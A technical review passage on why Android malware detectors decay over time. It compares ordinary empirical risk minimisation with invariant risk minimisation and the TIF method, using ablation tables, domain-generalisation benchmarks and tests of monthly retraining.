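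The stability of false alarms also depends on how researchers collected the apps. Chow and colleagues (2025) found that the false-alarm rates of five detectors stayed steady on API Graph but varied much more on the collection used in 2023. Nearly all of API Graph's goodware is available on Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, an archive of malware samples. The detectors may therefore have been identifying goodware by its source, which would keep false alarms rare even if legitimate apps were changing.

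## Training a detector to ignore associations that change

If ERM is responsible for part of the decay, training on the same apps with a different objective should reduce it. Capping Drebin's unstable weights tested this, but required a separate ranking of the features and applied only to a linear detector. Invariant learning instead compares time windows during training and penalises associations that differ between them. Zheng and colleagues built TIF, an invariant learning method for neural detectors. It raised DeepDrebin's score in every test year, but only part of the improvement came from the penalty on changing associations.

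### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into a list of numbers, and the classifier *w* turns those numbers into a decision. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment at once, and among such models it picks the one with the lowest total loss:

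minimise Σ Rᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over all environments *e*, where *w* must also minimise Rᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment separately

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* ∘ Φ means applying *w* to the output of Φ. For a malware detector trained with cross-entropy, the condition requires apps with the same representation to be equally likely to be malware in every environment.

Checking this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment every time the representation changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a cheaper penalty. They let Φ produce the model's final score, multiply the score by a number *w*, and fix *w* at 1. For each environment, they then calculate how steeply the loss would rise if *w* increased slightly:

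total = Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means the scores are the right size for that environment. A negative slope means larger scores would reduce the loss, so the model is underconfident there, while a positive slope means it is overconfident. λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ = 0 and the environments are of equal size, the method is ordinary ERM.

In the two-feature example, the two halves of 2014 can serve as environments:

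| Detector | Weights of U and S | Slope, early 2014 | Slope, late 2014 | Sum of squared slopes | Total loss before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.20 and 1.39 | −0.064 | +0.064 | 0.0081 | 0.50 |
| S alone | 0 and 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The ERM detector is underconfident in early 2014, when U is right 95% of the time, and overconfident in late 2014, when U is right 85% of the time. ERM arrives at these weights because the two slopes cancel in the pooled data. Squaring the slopes before adding them prevents them from cancelling. If the developer shuffled the apps before dividing them, both slopes would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

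The detector that uses S alone has a lower total than the ERM detector only if the penalty weight λ is above about 61, and any finite λ leaves U with at least a little weight. Accuracy on other apps from 2014 doesn't help choose λ, because the ERM detector scores 90% on them and the detector that uses S alone scores 80%. In one set of experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues instead used one particular environment to help choose λ.

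IRM worked well on the coloured digits described earlier, even though the link between colour and label differed only modestly between the two training groups. Its network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where the ERM network had scored 17.1%. The best possible rule that ignores colour would score 75% on both.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, an invariance found in training extends to new environments if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. This condition is hard to meet with malware data. With 10,000 features and a representation of 100 numbers, the theorem requires about 10,000 environments, and splitting a year of apps by month gives only twelve. Two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they had no comparable proof for neural networks.

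The penalty also responds to changes in how common malware is. Suppose half of malware and a tenth of goodware request a certain permission. If malware rises from 10% to 30% of all apps between one month and the next, the proportion of apps with that permission that are malware rises from 36% to 68%. The permission would then be penalised as unstable, although each class still requests it at the same rate.

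### How TIF trains a detector

Zheng and colleagues date each app by its first submission to VirusTotal, because the dates stored in apps are unreliable. They divide the 2014 apps into twelve monthly environments and train in two stages:

1. The network learns to classify the apps in each month, with an extra loss that organises its representation. The objective averages over months, so a month with few apps counts as much as a busy one.
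2. Training continues from the resulting weights, with the optimiser reset. The extra loss now applies to all months together, and an invariance penalty joins it.

The first stage omits the penalty because a network that starts from random weights has learned little at that point. Applying the penalty from the beginning could suppress associations before the network had learned which were useful.

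The extra loss, multi-proxy contrastive learning, addresses the variety within each class. Ordinary contrastive learning moves representations of apps in the same class together and those of apps in different classes apart. This works poorly for malware because an advertising program and a program that locks the screen have little in common, and a large malware family can dominate the result. TIF therefore gives each class several proxies, each a point in the representation space that stands for a group of similar apps.

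For every app, the method calculates a weight for each proxy of its class from how similar the two are. A balancing step spreads the apps over the proxies, so that one big family can't claim them all. The loss for an app is then

−Σ (weight of proxy *j*) × ln *p*ⱼ, over the proxies with the largest weights

where *p*ⱼ is the app's similarity to proxy *j* converted into a probability across the proxies of its class. The loss falls as apps gather around their own proxies. Another term keeps malware proxies away from goodware proxies, and the proxies themselves shift gradually towards the apps assigned to them.

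The second-stage objective adds up three parts:

classification loss + α × contrastive loss + β × invariance penalty

All this makes training slower but not detection. One pass over the training data took 3.8 seconds with TIF and 1.2 seconds without it.

### The invariance penalty is not new

Zheng and colleagues call their penalty invariant gradient alignment. It multiplies the detector's score by a separate number sₑ for each environment:

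penalty = average over environments of (slope of Rᵉ(sₑ × Φ) at sₑ = 1)²

TIF's penalty is equivalent to the original IRM penalty, although TIF gives each environment its own multiplier, sₑ, and the original uses a single multiplier, *w*, for all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues fix *w* at 1 and calculate the slope of the loss with respect to *w* separately in each environment, which gives the same number as the slope with respect to sₑ at 1. TIF averages the squared slopes instead of adding them up, but a different value of β makes up for that.

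The two penalties would differ if training could change each sₑ. Zheng and colleagues' formula evaluates the slope at 1, and their algorithm resets every sₑ to 1 before calculating the slope, although they describe the multiplier as updating during training. Letting the multipliers adapt would defeat the purpose of the penalty. In the two-feature example, a multiplier slightly above 1 for early 2014 and slightly below 1 for late 2014 would bring both slopes to zero while the detector still relied on U.

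"Alignment" is also a loose description, because the penalty pushes every slope towards zero, not just towards the other slopes. TIF's additions to IRM are the choice of months as environments, the contrastive loss and the two-stage schedule.

### Results on later apps

The tests train on apps from 2014 and average three runs with different random seeds:

| Test year | Plain DeepDrebin | DeepDrebin with TIF | Gain from TIF |
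|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.069 |
| 2016 | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.064 |
| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.063 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.794 | 0.068 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.769 | 0.056 |
| 2020 | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.032 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.028 |
| 2022 | 0.661 | 0.688 | 0.027 |

The gain in 2015 is large for a method that uses no additional data. Month by month, the detector's scores were close to those of one that Zheng and colleagues retrained with true labels throughout that year. TIF also helped detectors with quite different inputs. MalScan, which measures how central sensitive calls are in an app's call structure, improved its 2015 score from 0.842 to 0.902. BERTroid, which feeds an app's permissions to a language model, went from 0.771 to 0.833.

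The scores still fall, and DeepDrebin with TIF is down to about 0.65 by 2025. The detector with TIF started from a higher score than the plain one but lost more between 2015 and 2022, 0.240 compared with 0.198. A method that had removed most of the unstable associations should have produced a visibly flatter curve, even though a higher score has further to fall. By 2021, the capped version of Drebin that Zheng and colleagues tested did as well as the full TIF method.

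These appear to be macro-F1 scores, like the others from Zheng and colleagues, and they make the later results look better than they are. If a tenth of the apps are malware, a detector that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.47. A macro-F1 of 0.65 with a goodware F1 of 0.98 would mean a malware F1 of 0.32.

TIF helped more with malware families from the training data than with new ones. In the ten-segment test described in the previous section, these were the scores at either end:

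| | Plain, first segment | TIF, first segment | Plain, last segment | TIF, last segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.714 | 0.756 |
| New families | 0.903 | 0.918 | 0.658 | 0.682 |

This order is expected, because twelve months of Airpush samples can show which of the family's features come and go, but contain no information about what is particular to a family that doesn't exist yet. The doubts about the family labels apply here too. TIF again hardly changed the decline in the score, which on known families was 0.193 with TIF and 0.197 without it.

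A detector that performs better at the start can still go longer before its performance becomes unacceptable. In a test of repeated updating, TIF reduced the number of updates from 65 to 38. But the rule that triggers an update depends on true labels, so a developer would have to keep labelling new apps to know when to update. Avoiding 27 updates therefore saves retraining and redeployment, but not necessarily much labelling.

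### Which part of TIF helps

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of the detector with some parts of TIF missing. This is how much each version gained over plain DeepDrebin:

| Test year | First contrastive stage | Both contrastive stages | First contrastive stage and penalty | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | +0.043 | +0.054 | +0.041 | +0.069 |
| 2016 | +0.034 | +0.041 | +0.043 | +0.064 |
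| 2017 | +0.031 | +0.030 | +0.041 | +0.063 |
| 2018 | +0.034 | +0.024 | +0.045 | +0.068 |
| 2019 | +0.034 | +0.029 | +0.052 | +0.056 |
| 2020 | +0.019 | +0.031 | +0.043 | +0.032 |
| 2021 | +0.015 | +0.031 | +0.042 | +0.028 |
| 2022 | +0.006 | +0.025 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 2023 | −0.001 | +0.020 | +0.024 | +0.027 |

The rows from 2016 onwards come from the preprint, which gives a 2015 score of 0.902 instead of 0.913 for both contrastive stages.

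Most of the first-year gain, which is the result Zheng and colleagues emphasise, comes from a better-organised representation and not from penalising associations that change. Of the total gain of 0.069 in 2015, the first contrastive stage alone accounts for 0.043, and both contrastive stages together account for 0.054. Adding the penalty to the first stage lowers the score by 0.002, while adding it to both stages raises it by 0.015.

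The penalty helps more in later years, at least without the second contrastive stage. The benefit of the first contrastive stage alone shrinks to zero in 2023. Adding the penalty to that stage changes performance by −0.002 in 2015, 0.010 in 2017, 0.027 in 2021 and 0.025 in 2023. The ERM explanation predicts this pattern, since giving up unstable associations should reduce performance at first and improve it once those associations have changed.

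With both contrastive stages in place, however, the penalty adds 0.044 in 2018 but almost nothing from 2020 to 2022, when the full method does worse than the version without the second contrastive stage. The second stage draws together apps of the same class from all months, which may interfere with the penalty over longer periods. With three runs per version, differences of less than about 0.01 are weak evidence, but the full method trails by 0.011 in 2020 and by 0.014 in 2021.

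Two comparisons would help to separate the causes. The first would test a network with the invariance penalty but no contrastive learning, which the published tests lack. The second would train TIF on random groups of apps instead of months. Even the first contrastive stage trains month by month, so some of its benefit could come from the dates. Random groups would remove any such benefit while leaving everything else the same.

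The gain probably doesn't come from smaller weights in general or from contrastive learning alone. With a standard penalty on large weights, DeepDrebin scored 0.869 in 2015, and with early stopping it scored 0.833. Guided Retraining, which uses contrastive learning to refine the representations of apps that are hard for a detector to classify, lowered DeepDrebin's score from 0.859 to 0.814 in 2015 and from 0.638 to 0.413 in 2023.

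The length of the environments matters about as much as any component. Zheng and colleagues use month-long environments because they gave the best score in the first test year. Quarters scored 0.915 in 2015, compared with 0.928 for months, but did better from 2019 onwards, by 0.032 in 2020 and 0.033 in 2021. In those two years, using quarters instead of months raised the score by as much as TIF's advantage over plain DeepDrebin. Longer windows contain more apps and differ more from one another, which makes lasting associations easier to tell from passing ones. A developer in 2014 would not have had these test results and would have had to choose a length based on how long the detector was to stay in use.

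### Are `USER_PRESENT` and `PACKAGE_ADDED` stable?

Zheng and colleagues argue that TIF works because the network learns what adware has to do, whatever the code looks like. Their examples are the permission to check the network state and the system messages `USER_PRESENT` and `PACKAGE_ADDED`. But Angioni and colleagues rank both messages among the most unstable features of 2014.

The case study in the appendix of the revised paper gives the ten most important features for three groups of adware. These are the ranks of the three examples:

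| Feature | Network | Airpush in training | Later Airpush | Hiddad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `USER_PRESENT` | TIF | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| `USER_PRESENT` | plain DeepDrebin | – | – | 2 |
| `PACKAGE_ADDED` | TIF | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| `PACKAGE_ADDED` | plain DeepDrebin | – | 7 | 3 |
| Permission to check the network state | TIF | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Permission to check the network state | plain DeepDrebin | – | – | – |

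TIF's lists do change less than plain DeepDrebin's. Eight of TIF's ten features for the training Airpush apps remain in its list for later Airpush apps, and seven are in its list for Hiddad. For plain DeepDrebin, the numbers are five and three. But the contrast between purpose and implementation is weaker than Zheng and colleagues suggest. For Hiddad, the family missing from training, plain DeepDrebin relies on the two messages almost as much as TIF does. And four of the eight features that remain in TIF's Airpush lists are web addresses or identifiers: the layout-file identifier, the Google Play address and two addresses of the RevMob advertising network.

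The two kinds of feature are also hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues count the call `getRunningTasks` as a brittle implementation detail, yet in the preprint they present the permission `GET_TASKS`, which Android originally required for that call, as a sign of lasting malicious intent. ERM also does not always give the two messages little weight. In Angioni and colleagues' plain Drebin, the messages' weights were among the largest of the listed features.

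The disagreement arises partly because T-stability and the IRM penalty measure different things. As shown earlier, T-stability counts a sign of malware as unstable if it becomes rarer in malware, even if it becomes rarer in goodware by the same proportion. The IRM penalty depends on how likely an app with a given score is to be malware, so it should do little to discourage a detector from using such a feature.

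A changing mix of malware could also reconcile the findings. Suppose 60% of adware, 5% of other malware and 3% of goodware listen for a message, and a tenth of all apps are malware. If adware falls from 70% to 40% of malware, the share of malware that listens for the message drops from 44% to 27%, so the message has a clearly negative T-stability. The proportion of malware among apps that listen for it falls from 62% to 50%. The message has become a weaker sign of malware in general but remains exactly as good a sign of adware. Angioni and colleagues measured all malware, whereas the case study covers only two adware families.

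The period may matter too. The slopes that Angioni and colleagues report describe 2014, and a decline in that year may not have continued. The high ranks in TIF's lists show that the network relied on the two messages in some later adware, but the messages may no longer have separated malware from goodware. Settling the question would require yearly figures for how often each message occurs in adware, in other malware and in goodware, which neither study reports.

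The yearly scores are consistent with such features losing value slowly. If the two messages stayed useful for several years and then faded, a network that kept them would have a clear lead at first, and a detector that capped them would gradually catch up. TIF's lead over the capped Drebin fell from 0.104 in 2015 to 0.001 in 2021. But the two detectors differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

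### Two alternatives to an invariance penalty

APIGraph, which shares its name with one of the Android collections, changes the features but not the training objective. It groups Android's functions into 2,000 clusters by meaning and replaces each call with its cluster's number. If a new version of Android replaces a function with another that does the same job, the app's features stay the same and the old weight still applies.

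In tests by Zheng and colleagues, APIGraph raised DeepDrebin's score from 0.859 to 0.868 in 2015, made no difference in 2018, and lowered the score slightly in 2023, from 0.638 to 0.635. Renamed or replaced functions therefore seem to cause little of the decay in this detector. Clustering also can't help with a function such as `getSystemService`, which kept its name and purpose while its association with malware reversed.

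SCRR filters features by how fast a model learns them. The training biases described earlier give some support for this criterion, because networks often learn an easy but unreliable feature before a harder, lasting one. In the two-feature example, the earlier formula gives an initial learning speed over 2014 of 0.8 for U and 0.6 for S, so a filter against quickly learned features would correctly remove U.

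But how fast a model learns a feature is only an indirect measure of the feature's stability. If the training data also included an equal number of apps from 2015, U would match the label 75% of the time and its initial speed would be 0.5. The model would then learn S first, and the same filter would remove S, the stable feature. Speed measured on pooled apps can't distinguish a feature that is right 75% of the time in every period from one that has fallen from 95% to 60%, but comparing dated environments can.

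## Plain training against its rivals on other changing data

TIF beat ERM in its designers' tests. In other fields, methods built to replace ERM have often beaten it in their designers' tests but failed to beat a carefully tuned ERM model in independent comparisons. If ERM usually performs as well as its rivals, it is harder to attribute the decay of malware detectors to ERM.

### Images from several sources

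The best-known comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which tested ERM against eight alternatives, including IRM, on seven collections of images. Each collection has several groups, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each group in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

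Average accuracy depended more on how they picked among the 20 settings than on the method:

| Images used to pick the settings | ERM | IRM | Best method | ERM, coloured digits only | IRM, coloured digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training groups | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training group in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
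| Images from the test group | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average. *ERM++* (2023) improved ERM's tuning further and outperformed all the recent methods on the same benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the original finding as the motivation for a similar check on models that combine several kinds of input.

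The coloured digits are the exception, and the only collection in which the link between a feature and the label changes by design. In the other six, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, the group changes what the images look like but probably not which label fits an image. That is a change in P(x), which a flexible ERM model can often handle. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) makes the same distinction in theory. It proves that when P(y | x) differs between groups, pooling them is suboptimal and a model that uses group information can do strictly better.

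IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points on the coloured digits, but only when the settings were chosen using images from the test group. Someone building a malware detector can't do the same, because they have no apps from next year. When the settings were chosen using random images from the training groups, IRM's advantage disappeared, as we would expect from the two-feature example.

ERM also had advantages that a Drebin-style detector lacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength partly to a larger network and to random crops, flips and colour changes during training. They describe these alterations as a way of removing features, since a network can't rely on colour if the colours keep changing. There is no equally obvious list of harmless alterations for an app's permissions and API calls.

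### Data that change over the years

*Wild-Time* is closer to the malware problem because its groups are periods of time. In it, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared 13 methods on six tasks, training on earlier data and testing on later data. To adapt invariance methods, they slid a window along the training period and treated each position as an environment. Besides IRM, they tried CORAL, which makes the averages and correlations of the learned features match across environments, and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to environments with a high loss.

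These are the scores in percent (accuracy, except for deaths in hospital, where 50 is guessing):

| Task | ERM, training period | ERM, later data | IRM, later data | CORAL, later data | GroupDRO, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
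| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 39.1 |

The invariance methods clearly did worse than ERM on three tasks and roughly tied with it on the news headlines. They scored three to five points higher than ERM at predicting deaths in hospital, but ERM's score on that task had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs.

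Some of the rivals may have lost to plain training for reasons that have little to do with invariance. On the satellite images, eight different methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on one period after another, all scored between 43.9% and 45.0%. A shared problem in how these methods were run, such as too little training, seems more likely than eight separate failures. The windows also overlap, so neighbouring environments share most of their data, which hides part of the change that the penalty is supposed to detect. Yao and colleagues also chose the settings using random samples from the training period, as in the first row of the image results.

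The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt the remedies, but it doesn't clear ERM, which lost accuracy on every task.

Some newer methods try to track how the data changes. LoTiC, the method in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026), models how the right classifier changes over time and extrapolates. It ranked first in nine of ten settings on four real-world benchmarks, against baselines that included ERM. In an artificial test with two crescent-shaped classes that rotate steadily, ERM on a small language model got 18.5% of the later points wrong, training on only the latest period got 12.7% wrong, and LoTiC got 0.6% wrong. Steady rotation is the ideal case for extrapolation, whereas the share of malware containing `www.google.com` could not have kept rising as it did in 2014.

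### What an invariance penalty can miss

An invariance penalty can't discourage reliance on an unstable feature if that feature's relationship to the label is the same in every training environment. Suppose U in the two-feature example had matched the label 90% of the time throughout 2014 and dropped to 60% only in 2015. The ERM detector would have been correctly confident in both halves of 2014, so its penalty would be zero and IRM would return the same detector.

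Having too few environments causes a less obvious failure. Suppose the detector also has a second unstable feature, V, which improves while U declines:

| | Early 2014 | Late 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U matches the label | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| V matches the label | 85% | 95% | 60% |
| When U and V agree, they are right | 99% | 99% | 69% |
| Accuracy of the ERM detector | 96% | 96% | 74% |
| Accuracy of S alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

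U and V are each unstable, but their sum looks perfectly stable in 2014. ERM gives them equal weights of 2.34, and S determines the prediction only when they disagree. That detector has a penalty of exactly zero, so IRM leaves it unchanged however large λ is. A third time window in which both features were right 85% of the time would reveal that the sum is unstable.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves a general version of this for a simplified model of the data. With a linear representation, IRM is guaranteed to find the stable classifier only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. TIF has twelve monthly environments, while Angioni and colleagues found about 100 clearly unstable features in Drebin. Twelve might still be enough if those features change together in a few large groups, as the strings of one malware family would, but not if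 they change independently.

The result is worse for neural networks. A network can have almost no penalty on its training data and still behave like an ERM network on data that differ enough from the training data, even though the penalty was meant for such data.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical form of the penalty can miss an obvious invariance in very simple problems and lead to worse generalisation than ERM, even with unlimited data. With limited data, it is also "extremely fragile to sampling". TIF uses this form on monthly groups in which many features occur only a few times.

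Whether ERM's choice of classifier is a mistake can depend on the goal. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares two hypothetical classifiers. One is wrong 30% of the time in every environment, and the other is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower (25%), although its worst-case error is higher. For someone building a malware detector, that choice is wrong only if future data looks more like the environments where the second classifier is wrong half the time.

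### What a network represents and what its last layer uses

A network such as DeepDrebin could compute a stable feature in its hidden layers but give it too little weight in its output layer. Zheng and colleagues concluded that current detectors fail to learn stable, discriminative features, but an attribution method applied to the output can't show whether a feature is missing or has too little weight in the output layer.

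When image-recognition networks trained with ERM do poorly in new environments, the last layer is often at fault. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found evidence that these networks have already learned features good enough for the new environments. Their results imply that refitting only the last layer on a little labelled data from the new environment gives excellent performance.

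*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a related method that keeps the hidden layers of an ERM network and refits the last layer on a small set balanced so that the unstable feature no longer predicts the label. In the two-feature example, refitting on a set where U matches the label exactly half the time would reduce U's weight to zero and leave S's at 1.39. But balancing the set requires knowing which feature is unstable.

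Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. The method could improve accuracy for the group the model classified least accurately, but the model remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

No published study appears to have tested retraining only the last layer of a neural-network malware detector. The closest evidence is that linear detectors, which consist only of a last layer, have been retrained successfully on an old list of strings. That doesn't show whether DeepDrebin's hidden layers preserve the information in those strings. A direct test would freeze the hidden layers of a network trained on apps from 2014, refit the 402 numbers of its last layer on a few hundred apps from 2018, and compare the result with full retraining.

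By contrast, *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) argues that a few new samples are not enough unless the network also learns features that are consistent between old and new malware. Its method trains the representation to make old and new data look alike, and it detected drifted malware significantly better than existing retraining methods. This suggests that the hidden layers matter too, at least for detectors that take a program's control flow as input.

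### Random or time-ordered validation

If the choice of settings matters this much, so does the validation set used to choose them. Cai and Ye found that random validation worked better than the usual time-ordered kind, and they separated two causes. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the same validation and test sets, improved performance by 1.62% on average. Making the gap between training and validation data more like the gap between training and test data improved it by 0.59%.

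Their own division trains on the newest data and validates on the oldest. Compared with the usual time-ordered division, averaged over 11 types of model:

| Validation set | Change in performance | Change in the spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +2.17% | +154% |
| Oldest data | +2.18% | +17% |

Validating on the oldest data assumes that predicting earlier data is about as hard as predicting later data. This is plausible for delivery times or weather, which have weekly or yearly cycles, but it would fail when a feature is steadily losing its predictive value. In the two-feature example, a developer who trained on late 2014 and validated on early 2014 would see U score 95% and trust it even more.

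Maillet and Marais (2023), in *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift*, recommend validating malware detectors on the most recent data possible. Their model, trained on EMBER, detected 15.2% more of the malicious Windows files from 2020 to 2023 than a baseline network. They also reduced the number of features and changed the loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the validation set.

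### Android detectors with monthly updates

TIF has also had a test outside its original paper, although Lorenzo Cavallaro worked on both. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, present AURORA, a framework for checking whether a detector stays reliable over time. They used an extended version of the Google Play collection that Chow and colleagues built, trained ten detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021, and then gave each detector new labels every month for the apps it was least sure about. These are the average F1 scores from July 2022 to December 2024, over five runs:

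| New labels a month | DeepDrebin | TIF | Random forest | Drebin | DRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.299 | 0.305 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.331 |
| 100 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.280 | 0.253 | 0.360 |
| 200 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.287 | 0.402 |
| 400 | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.304 | 0.435 |

TIF and DeepDrebin perform almost equally well. With 400 labels a month, both also lost about 1.2 points of F1 a month. DRMD, the best of the ten at every labelling budget, uses reinforcement learning and has no invariance penalty. It also retrains on every labelled app, while DeepDrebin and TIF update on at most the latest 5,000.

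That limit seriously handicaps TIF in particular, because TIF compares months. The 2021 data contain about 5,700 apps a month, so the first updates must have drawn almost entirely on the end of 2021. With 50 labels a month, those apps still made up most of the 5,000 at the end of the test. TIF therefore had one large month and a series of tiny ones to compare, and the tiny months contained apps chosen for being hard to classify. The experiment shows that TIF adds nothing under this updating scheme, but it doesn't contradict the original result, in which TIF trained once on twelve full months.

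DeepDrebin's confidence was also a slightly better indicator of its errors. With 400 labels a month, 30.3% of its errors were among the 400 apps it classified with the least confidence, compared with 27.5% for TIF and 11.7% for a random choice.

### Is malware a special case?

Defenders of the ERM explanation can reply that malware changes more, and in a more regular way, than the data in these benchmarks. Much of the image benchmark involves no change in P(y | x), whereas `getSystemService` went from a weak sign of malware to a strong sign of goodware. ERM lost 4 to 19 points in *Wild-Time*, while the F1 of the LAMDA model fell by half, though the measures differ and the comparison is rough. Whole groups of strings also become common or rare together as malware families spread or disappear, and this pattern could be easier to detect with an invariance penalty than gradual changes in fashion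 or news.

Strong drift alone does not give TIF an advantage, though. All ten of Herzog and colleagues' detectors declined in every run despite monthly updates, so the drift was severe, but TIF still only matched DeepDrebin. Not all Android data drift this much. Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older collections with monthly updates. F1 hardly changed over time on API Graph, mostly rose on a collection from AndroZoo, and fell by at most 0.55 points a month on Transcendent, which contains apps from 2014 to 2018.

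The argument from regularity is more promising but has had only limited testing. TIF's large gains all come from detectors trained on apps from 2014. Chow and colleagues warn of "temporal luck", where a single split into training and test years happens to favour one method. A fairer test would train TIF and an equally well-tuned DeepDrebin on several years, using twelve full months of apps each time and updating neither detector afterwards.
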